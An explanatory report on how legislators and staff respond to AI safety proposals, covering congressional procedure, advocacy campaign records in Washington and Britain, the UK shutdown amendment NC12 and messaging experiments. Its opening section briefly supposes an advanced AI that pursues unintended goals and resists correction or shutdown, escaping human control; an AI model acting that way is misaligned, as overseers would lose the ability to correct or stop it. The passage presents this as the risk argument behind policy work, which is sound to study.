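# How receptive legislators and their staff are to AI safety proposals, and what that makes possible

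## How a congressional office handles a proposal, and what counts as receptiveness

AI safety proposals are measures meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. They include mandatory testing of new models, duties to report dangerous incidents, licences for developers and limits on development. Only Congress can write such a measure into federal statute. It has 535 voting members, each with an office, and committees and party leaders decide what those members vote on. Anyone promoting a proposal has to judge how receptive an office is, meaning how much it will do to support the proposal. An office may only take a meeting, or the member may put time into the proposal, vote for it or risk their reputation on it.

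Many of these proposals rest on the catastrophic-risk argument, the claim that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A small malicious group might use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, to gain the expertise to build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, which until now has required scarce specialists. AI could also cause a catastrophe without a malicious user. Developers train AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals line by line, so a system may come to pursue something its developers never intended, and they have no dependable way of checking. A capable enough system would then have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from its goal, and people might no longer be able to direct it. Those who fear this loss of control usually have in mind superintelligence,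 AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Proponents want a law because competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone, and they want it early because nobody could repair the harm afterwards. Critics doubt that AI systems will acquire such goals or such power soon, and some expect early rules to entrench the largest companies or give China an advantage.

### Who does what in an office

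Someone with a proposal usually starts with the member's staff. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how offices usually divide the work, based on 1,377 job advertisements that members' offices placed over about ten years. The description is a rough guide because the sample may not be representative and the same job title can cover different work in different offices.

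The first meeting is usually with a legislative assistant, who drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and meets advocacy groups. The job advertisements assign this person between one and nine issues, and AI is rarely the only one. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), from a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, lists the issues covered by one new legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky: labor and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications, and emerging technologies. A policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis has a narrower portfolio, which includes AI, export controls and data center permitting.

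The legislative director ranks above the assistants and runs the legislative team. In the House, the director briefs the member on all policy matters, and in the Senate, the director oversees the recommendations on how to vote. The director typically reports to the chief of staff, as in an April 2026 job listing from the office of Puerto Rico's resident commissioner in HVAPS's *Member and Committee Openings* (2026), the House's weekly job bulletin. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and deals with party leaders and committees on the member's behalf. According to the Gerontological Society of America's job guide *Chief of Staff or Administrative Assistant*, the chief of staff also evaluates the political outcomes of legislative proposals. A proposal can therefore satisfy the assistant on its merits and still be stopped by the chief of staff because it would annoy a donor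 or a committee chair. The member makes the final decision, and only the member can introduce a bill or vote.

Many offices also have a fellow, a temporary adviser who often has technical training and whose salary may come from an outside organisation. TechCongress (2026) advertises fellowships in which the fellow reports directly to a senior staffer and does much the same work as other staff. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows from the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit active in AI policy, in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A fellow's enthusiasm is weak evidence about the office, because the fellow may have been enthusiastic before joining and may leave within the year. Some fellows do stay in Congress, and according to TechCongress, 35 of its alumni were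 serving as congressional staffers by December 2025.

Congressional offices are short of expertise, which gives them a reason to take meetings on AI whether or not they agree with the advocate. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staffers called access to good nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups filling the gap. An aide who asks an advocate many good questions may simply be trying to learn about AI.

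### Committee staff and party leaders

A member's own staff can get the member to speak, sign or sponsor, but they usually cannot advance a bill, because that power lies with the committees. Committee staff work on hearings, markups and reports (Pontius and Bullock, *Congressional Staff*, 2003). The Congressional Institute's *positions in congressional committee offices* (2007) describes the staff director, who heads the committee staff, as the chair's top policy and political adviser, with a minority counterpart who serves the ranking member, the other party's lead on the committee. A committee counsel whom the chair trusts can put a paragraph into the text the committee will vote on, while an assistant to a member who does not sit on the committee can perhaps deliver one more cosponsor.

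Party leaders have the next say over a bill. The House majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. The Senate majority leader proposes the agenda but has few formal tools for forcing it through, and has to bargain with the minority and often with individual senators. The majority party also supplies every committee chair. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so these posts will change hands when the new Congress opens in January 2027. A ranking Democrat's interest therefore matters more than it did in October, and a Republican chair's promise about next spring now means little.

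### From draft to signature

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the standard route for a bill, which many bills do not follow. An office with an idea usually takes it to Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan attorneys who turn policy into statutory language. The office may then circulate a "Dear Colleague" letter to collect cosponsors, members who add their names in support. After the member introduces the bill in the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. The Senate almost always refers a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. No committee is dedicated to AI, so a Senate AI bill might go to Commerce, Judiciary, Homeland Security or Armed Services, depending on what it regulates and which agency it puts in charge.

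Most bills stop in committee, because committees receive far more than they can pursue and the chair chooses which to take up. The chair can grant a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and members question them. A hearing publicises an issue, but it commits nobody to a bill, and a bill can advance without one. The markup matters more. At this meeting, the committee votes on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the proposal, so a markup notice is a much better sign than a hearing notice.

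A reported bill then needs floor time. The House passes most of its bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. More contested bills go through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, and need only a simple majority to pass the House.

Bills are harder to pass in the Senate, where a simple majority can't end debate on ordinary legislation. Opponents can therefore filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. To stop them, supporters must file a cloture motion with at least 16 signatures, wait two days of session and win the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Supporters may have to go through this twice, once to bring the bill up and once to end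 debate on it. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010, so a contested AI bill needs votes from both parties. It also needs a majority leader willing to give it days that could have gone to nominations or other bills.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. One chamber can accept the other's bill, the two can trade amendments, or a conference committee can negotiate a compromise. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors generally have to accommodate the president's position well before final passage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*, a bill stays pending only until the final adjournment of its two-year Congress. Any AI bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 that has not passed by early January 2027 will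 need a sponsor to reintroduce it under a new number, quite possibly before a different committee chair.

### Two shortcuts: unanimous consent and must-pass bills

The Senate can pass a measure by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote or the cloture process, if no senator objects. A senator can place a "hold" by telling the party leader in advance that he or she would object, and the leader will then usually not ask for consent. One objection is enough to block this route, even for a measure with the sixty votes needed for cloture. Unanimous consent therefore works well for small measures that nobody dislikes, such as a study or a reporting requirement, but poorly for binding rules on large AI companies, because a company needs to persuade only one senator to object.

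A must-pass bill is one that Congress is expected to enact on schedule, so members try to attach other measures to it. The standard example is the annual defense authorization, which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. Senate rules make attaching measures easier because most amendments there don't have to relate to the bill's subject, while House amendments do unless the Rules Committee waives the requirement. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organised federal AI research, became law as part of a defense bill that Congress enacted over President Trump's veto. The AI provisions alone probably would not have won the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto.

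However, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees dominate the final negotiation over the defense bill, and they can drop a provision that either chamber has already passed if it threatens the rest of the bill. An advocate who hears that a measure is "going in the defense bill" should ask which of those negotiators has agreed to keep it there.

### A ladder of receptiveness

These procedures provide a way to rank an office's actions. Each step below usually requires more of the office than the one above it, and the examples come from AI policy.

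| Step | Example | What the office spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a meeting | A legislative assistant gives an advocacy group half an hour | Staff time |
| Voices concern in private | The assistant says that the member worries about loss of control | Almost nothing, since no record exists |
| Speaks in public | Senator Richard Blumenthal raises the threat to humanity's existence at a 2023 hearing | A few minutes and some exposure to ridicule |
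| Signs a statement or letter | Representative Ted Lieu signs the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk | A lasting public position, with no legal text to defend |
| Sponsors a bill | Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025 | Drafting time and ownership of specific terms |
| Uses procedural power | Senator Maria Cantwell, as chair of the Commerce Committee, holds a 2024 markup that includes a bill to put the federal AI Safety Institute into law | A scarce place on the agenda, and favours from colleagues |
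| Votes | The Senate votes 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | A recorded choice that opponents can use |

Taking a meeting requires little of a congressional office because meetings are part of the job. The Congressional Research Service found that meeting with constituents and advocacy groups is one of a legislative assistant's ordinary duties, and the same assistant may see a technology company's lobbyist an hour later and be just as attentive. Expressing concern in private requires even less, since a staffer can do so sincerely without binding the member, and nobody outside the room can hold the office to it. The totals from advocates' briefing campaigns mostly count meetings and private expressions of concern, which is one reason to read them with care.

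Speaking publicly commits a member a little more, but the content of the remarks matters. The hearing in the table was the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's session with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; TechCongress' *our impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise it. Blumenthal, who chaired, read out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Blumenthal was plainly worried, but not yet about the threat to humanity's existence. Two years later he was sponsoring a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing, so firmer action can still follow a vague early remark.

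Even sponsorship is only a moderate commitment. Congress enacts a few percent of the bills introduced, and a sponsor who expects a bill to stall can take credit for it without having to answer for its effects. But an office is probably serious about a bill when the member sits on the committee that would consider it, recruits a cosponsor from the other party, or keeps pressing the chair for a markup after the press release has gone out.

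The order of the ladder is not strict. Voting with a majority of 99 carries little political risk for a senator, and the senators in that majority had several motives, including child safety, protection for musicians and states' rights. Placing a lone hold on a bill that one's own party leader wants is a far stronger act. How much an act shows also depends on what else the office could have done. Sponsoring a bill may be close to the most that a first-term member of the minority can do, but a committee chair who sponsors the same bill and never schedules it has given other business priority.

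### Kingdon's three streams

Even an office near the top of the ladder cannot produce a law by itself. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is a well-known account in political science of what else has to happen. Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects get serious attention while others, just as grave, wait for decades. He drew on 247 interviews about health and transportation, held between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government, and concluded that three streams run through government largely independently of one another.

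In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government ought to fix. Statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a focusing event (a sudden, visible incident such as a crash) can prompt this. Kingdon thought that focusing events seldom carry a subject far by themselves and mostly work by confirming a worry people already had. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and recombine for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Those that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable, and compatible with the values of the people who must adopt them. The political stream contains the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes of personnel such as a new president or a new majority.

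A policy window is the limited period in which the three streams can be joined. A change in the problem or political stream opens it, sometimes unpredictably and sometimes on schedule, as when a programme comes up for renewal. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, an attempt at action fails, the people in office change, or the event that opened it fades and nobody has a usable proposal. Kingdon called the people who join the streams "policy entrepreneurs". They invest their own time and reputation in a proposal and have it ready before the window opens.

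On Kingdon's account, concern alone does not open a policy window. A senator's fear of AI is evidence about the problem stream, but it does not show that there is a text 60 senators could accept and the president would sign. The Senate talks of September 2026 failed despite strong interest. Kingdon also found that presidents and prominent members of Congress have the most influence over which subjects government takes up, while congressional staff, academics and career officials have more influence over which solutions it considers. If that still holds, winning over staffers does more to improve a proposal's chances of being considered than to get AI onto the agenda.

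Kingdon's account is of limited use for forecasting. He based it on two policy areas in the 1970s, when the Senate used cloture far less than it does now, and the account is much easier to apply to a bill that has already passed or failed. He acknowledged that participants disagree about whether a window is open and sometimes guess wrong. Scheduled windows are the easiest to plan for, and for AI legislation they include the annual defense bill and the start of a new Congress.

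## Judging a meeting: what briefing campaigns have recorded

Congressional offices rarely publish accounts of their meetings, so most evidence of how they respond in private comes from the advocates who requested the meetings. Three sets of records are detailed enough to examine. Akash Wasil met congressional staffers in 2023, the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, and ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has briefed legislators in Britain, Canada and the United States since 2024. They asked for different things, which limits comparisons between their results, since an advocate who makes no request learns little beyond how friendly the staffer was.

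### Washington, 2023 to 2025

Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, shortly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made offices feel they ought to understand AI. He presented several dangers, of which loss of control was only one. Many staffers asked him for draft legislation, but he had none. He came away thinking that Congress had few settled views on AI and that many people there wanted to learn. He claimed only a modest effect, and thought he had mostly led staffers to think more about these dangers and rank them higher among their offices' AI priorities.

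Nobody outside those offices can check that. The meetings also can't yield a conversion rate, the share of briefed legislators who then do what they were asked, because there was no bill to sponsor or statement to sign. Another advocate, who had tried similar work in Washington from 2018, replied that staffers have a hundred other priorities, each with its own advocates, and that offices hire many of them for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil's record is now mainly of historical interest because the offices he met had barely begun to think about AI.

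The Center for AI Policy, founded in June 2023, set out to write the missing AI safety bill. When two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, recorded *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, they had met more than 50 staffers and were still drafting the bill. They published it as the Responsible AI Act in April 2024. It would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a small federal office that could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. It also contained liability rules, reporting duties for large sales of AI chips, and emergency powers. The Center revised the bill in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on a regulator, hoping to attract Republicans.

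By then Green-Lowe, the executive director, had counted 406 congressional meetings, held by a team that averaged about six staff. The team met fewer than 406 people, because many of the meetings were with the same aides. He wrote that his team saw most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour. If it had met the same aides every quarter for seven quarters, 406 meetings would mean about 58 people. The real number is probably higher because the team started small, but it is well short of 406.

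The Center's other results are more informative. Three offices accepted its edits to their own AI bills, including stronger powers for a safety office. Green-Lowe said all three members were senior but, citing Washington custom, did not name them. None of the bills passed. Several offices also invited proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, and the Center submitted fifteen. An office risks little politically by accepting an edit, but doing so means somebody read the text closely and trusted the advocate's judgement, which another half-hour meeting would not show. Green-Lowe did not list a sponsor for the Responsible AI Act itself among these successes.

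He gave this account in an appeal for money. The Center's usual donors had not renewed their support, and he warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days without new funding. Whether it closed by then is unconfirmed. He expected a closure to damage the Center's relationships with Congress and make the work harder for later advocates. So even if all 406 meetings went well, much of their value depended on the Center still being there when an office wanted help.

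### The British statement and its two conversion rates

ControlAI asked each British legislator to support a short public statement, which let outsiders check the results. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They declare that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

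This is strong language for a politician, but the signatories ask for less than a quick reading suggests. They attribute the warning about extinction to other people and make only the security claim themselves. The government had already promised the regulation they want, so a Labour MP who signs is asking Labour ministers to keep their promise. The statement doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI now campaigns for one, so a signature isn't evidence of support for a ban.

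Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and one in three agreed to support the statement. She reported this conversion rate, the earlier of two, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Just over a third of the legislators were MPs in the elected House of Commons, a similar share sat in the unelected House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI.

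In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post comparing British campaigns, lgonza and a co-author put the later rate at about 48.5 percent. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures.

The 48.5 percent counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they were briefed, and it leaves out everyone who signed without a meeting. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings would therefore overstate the rate, at 78 percent. At 48.5 percent, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so some 47 of the 125 may have come without a meeting. This estimate assumes that every meeting was a first briefing of one politician who had not yet signed.

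García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers September 2024 to February 2026, when she held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, of which 126 included a legislator and 14 involved only staff. If 48.5 percent of those 126 briefings led to a signature, they would account for about 61 of the campaign's supporters, who numbered just over 100 at the time. Around two in five supporters may therefore have signed without being briefed first, though colleagues may have held a few briefings without her.

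ControlAI attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez says supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI, and that public statements drew in people it had never contacted. If so, much of the support spread from one legislator to another, and the conversion rate is a poor predictor of the next meeting's outcome.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two is also hard to interpret. A third of 70 is about 23, so if ControlAI counted the same way both times, reaching 78 out of 160 took about 55 more signatures from 90 more briefings, or about six for every ten. The briefings may have improved, and later signatories had the reassurance of seeing more colleagues' names. Friends of existing supporters may have been easier to persuade, and some people briefed early may have signed late. The published totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish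 between these explanations.

García Martínez describes the growth in stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they took the risk alone. From there to 40 or 50, support grew in step with the number of briefings. After that, each new signature took less effort, and by early 2026 she believed the message was spreading "faster and faster".

The totals support her claim for 2025 but not for the months after. Signatures rose from about 23 in mid-May 2025 to just over 100 in December, or about 11 a month, and then to 125 in early May 2026, or about five a month. The figure of 23 excludes people who signed without a meeting, so the earlier rate was probably somewhat lower than 11. Growth may have slowed because ControlAI had already reached most of the people who were easy to persuade, or because its few staff had turned to parliamentary work.

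### From signatures to legislation

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. On 8 January, a speaker urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, the Lords debated a moratorium and an international agreement, and a speaker quoted the government's own AI Security Institute on the possibility of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debates put legislators' concern on the public record but did not change the law. When a peer raised superintelligence in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by the Institute's findings.

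The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the statement, went further. On 18 March 2026 he tabled new clause 12, or NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, as it explains in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The full wording is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Under it, regulations could empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system used there, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

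- that somebody or something had compromised a relevant network or information system
- that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise
- that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and the regulations would let operators apply to the High Court for relief. The government would have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

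The Commons reached NC12 on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, Sobel said that he would not push the clause to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. Two other Labour MPs, Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, spoke in favour of last-resort powers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisages when a compromise of their systems threatened national security, including by requiring them to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward. The government declined the clause, and no MP had to vote on it. British backbenchers often table amendments to draw out a minister's position, and by that standard NC12 succeeded.

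Sobel continued his efforts in the summer of 2026 with *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for Parliament's in-house magazine, The House. He asked the Lords to take up the shutdown power in the autumn and announced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gave 8 September as the date for the bill's introduction, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Sobel had introduced it. Both outlets cautioned that private members' bills, which individual members bring forward without government backing, seldom become law.

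The share of signatories who later do something harder is a more demanding measure than the briefing conversion rate. About 46 MPs had signed the statement, and Sobel and his co-sponsors, twelve MPs in all, put their names to legislative text. If all twelve were signatories, they make up about a quarter of the MPs who signed. Lgonza names only some of the co-sponsors as signatories, so the share may be lower.

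ControlAI has had little access to ministers, who control government bills. Using government disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry or its supporters, including 314 at the department responsible for technology. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting, and none at that department. As lgonza acknowledges, the two counts are not directly comparable, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. That choice helps explain why the campaign collected 125 signatures but has nothing in a government bill.

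### Canada and the United States

lgonza reports that a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months. In March, about two months before lgonza's report, Andrea Miotti (2026) wrote for ControlAI that the total for Canada and Germany together was more than 100. Both figures can be right if the Canadian total grew quickly that spring, but they are too imprecise to calculate a growth rate. The Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which Miotti, a colleague and several allied advocates testified. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings. It has since changed its request to Canadian lawmakers and now asks for a prohibition on superintelligence, but neither lgonza nor Miotti says how many of the 100 lawmakers support one.

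The American campaign is smaller. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress (about 3 percent) and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. ControlAI itself says it has briefed over 100 members and staff since mid-2025 on extinction risk and the need for a global prohibition.

ControlAI publishes a conversion rate for Britain, but its summaries of the American campaign don't say how many members made commitments. The British rate of 48.5 percent can't be applied to the 90 American offices to infer that 44 are supportive, because the campaigns differ in two ways. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings included the legislator, who could agree to sign during the meeting, whereas most American briefings seem to have been with staff, who cannot sign for the member. The American campaign also asks members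 to support a global prohibition, which goes well beyond the regulation that the British government has already promised.

### ControlAI against eight other British campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, judged its speed of recruitment to be at or near the top, and recommended that donors give it more money. They declared a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft.

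They compared how fast each campaign recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it held at launch. The last column below is a separate calculation from their figures that counts only MPs, because most of these campaigns were trying to win over MPs.

| Campaign and launch year | Support counted | Period | MPs per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 legislators, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 2.9 |
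| Zero Hour (2020), for a climate and nature bill | 246 legislators, 192 of them MPs | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (2011), for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005), for a climate law | 412 MPs who signed a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 1.4 at most |
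| Results UK (1986) | More than 375 legislators in all-party groups | 40 years | No breakdown |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not applicable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not applicable |

ControlAI gained 7.8 supporters a month among all legislators, about twice Zero Hour's rate. Among MPs alone, the two campaigns' rates were equal, and the People's Pledge and the Big Ask gained supporters much faster. ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. Lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for signatures that September. Counting from then gives a 20-month period and lowers the overall rate to about 6.3 a month.

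Still, the other campaigns had advantages ControlAI lacked. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had the support of 61 percent of the public before it launched, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there. Only one sitting legislator anywhere, Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on its subject. For a team that size, 46 MPs is a good result, even if it is not the record lgonza suggests.

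The Big Ask is the most useful comparison for anyone interested in whether campaigns lead to laws. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became the Climate Change Act two years later. But the Big Ask pressed an issue that most politicians already accepted, and it had a staff of 120 to 150, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs. It got a law even though MPs showed their support by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little and is a weaker form of support than ControlAI's. The number of politicians who sign up to a campaign is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to legislation.

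### What could inflate these records

Lawmakers choose whether to take a meeting, and those who accept are probably more curious or more worried than the rest. Miotti says that ControlAI approached every British lawmaker, and by lgonza's figures there are about 1,400 across the British legislatures. About 126 first briefings would mean that roughly one in eleven accepted in the first year and a half. The 48.5 percent applies only to that group. ControlAI corrected for one bias by leaving out politicians who already supported it, but it could not correct for the bias from meeting politicians who were already open to persuasion.

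Politeness inflates advocates' impressions of meetings more than it inflates the number of signatures they collect. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians and their staff will not say that an idea is stupid or that a meeting wasted their time. Wasil's record and most of the Center for AI Policy's rely on the advocate's sense of how meetings went, so politeness is more likely to distort them. Advocates can also mistake an office's unfamiliarity with an issue for interest in it. García Martínez quotes an advocate who found in December 2024 that at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

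The legislators and staff with the least power are often the easiest to reach. Green-Lowe concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would cause more offence. But he says his team repeatedly met legislative directors and committee counsels, who sometimes came to him for advice. That is a better sign of receptiveness, although he names no offices. In Britain, a quarter of ControlAI's signatories sit in devolved legislatures, which cannot pass UK-wide regulation. More than a third sit in the Lords, which can revise and delay most bills but usually has to give way to the Commons.

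The organisations also report their own results, and they need donors. Lgonza took the ControlAI figures from ControlAI's own reports and staff. Outsiders can check a public signature or a speech in Hansard, but not how many people turned down a meeting, what an unnamed office changed in a draft, or whether a hearing would have happened without the campaign.

The hardest problem in measuring a campaign's effect is that public attention is rising at the same time. García Martínez acknowledges that the speed of AI development and visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes were making legislators more interested during the campaign. By June 2026, MPs supporting NC12 were citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had at first withheld from general release. Some of those who signed in 2026 might have signed without ControlAI. A campaign could estimate its effect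 by briefing a randomly chosen half of a list of legislators and comparing the two halves before briefing the rest. None of these organisations reports having done so, and support spreading between colleagues would make any difference harder to detect.

One part of the British record withstands these objections well. When ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 legislators signed it. The staffers and MPs knew Parliament far better than ControlAI did, so their mistake is good evidence that legislators can be more willing to take a public position than insiders expect. It remains uncertain how much the briefings contributed to that willingness.

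### What to record after a meeting

The gaps in these records suggest what an advocate should write down. An impression such as "very receptive" is worth a line, but it should be separate from the facts, which someone should enter on the same day:

- **Who was there.** Note each person's job and committee, and whether the member attended in person.
- **How the meeting came about.** A cold email, a colleague's introduction and an invitation from the office are different starting points. Keep a count of refusals and unanswered requests as well, since nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without them.
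- **What they already thought.** Record earlier statements, votes and signatures, so that an existing supporter does not become a success of the meeting.
- **The exact request.** One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what he or she could actually do about the problem. If the advocate asked for nothing specific, write that down too.
- **The answer, in the office's own words.** "We'll look at it" should stay "we'll look at it". Note any question about which groups support or oppose the proposal. Green-Lowe heard it constantly, and he thought offices asked because they want to back bills that can pass.
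- **What the office did next, and when.** García Martínez looks for public support, introductions to colleagues and offers to host events. In Congress, add requests for bill text, edits and calls to committee staff. Check again after one month and after three, and record it when nothing has happened.
- **What else was going on.** A major AI incident, a new model or a burst of constituent emails in the same week may explain a change that would otherwise look like the meeting's doing.

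## Choosing the argument: what wins engagement from legislators

An advocate's notes can show that an office acted after a meeting, but they seldom show which argument persuaded it, because most advocates make several arguments at once to people who had already agreed to listen. A randomised experiment avoids both problems. In the best one on AI policy, two researchers varied the emails they sent to state legislators. Their results are a good guide to the form a message should take, but the researchers did not test the catastrophic-risk argument.

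### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, carried out the experiment in late 2021 and published it as *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Two messages told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls that gave only the think tank's background. In each pair, one message presented AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

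The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and competitive framings also did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), their summary of the work, reports that this held in both parties. Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had done little on AI.

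These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 5 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to between 6 and 7 in 100.

Opening a link is also weak evidence of support. It takes an office even less effort than a meeting, and the person who clicks may be an intern, or an opponent who wants to know what the other side is sending. Mostly it shows that the email stood out in the inbox, which is hard to do. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that when researchers sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators in the summer of 2020, 46 percent never opened any of them. The Schiffs' finding is still useful because it suggests that advocates can tell a story without losing attention, even on a technical subject. Penn State researchers found something similar outside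 AI. Policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of it, according to *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025).

Adam Zelizer measured a more demanding outcome, legislators' positions on real bills, in an experiment he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare positions on the bills a legislator had heard about with positions on the others. Everyone in the comparison had agreed to a meeting, which addresses a weakness in ControlAI's records. An organisation promoting several AI bills could copy this design cheaply.

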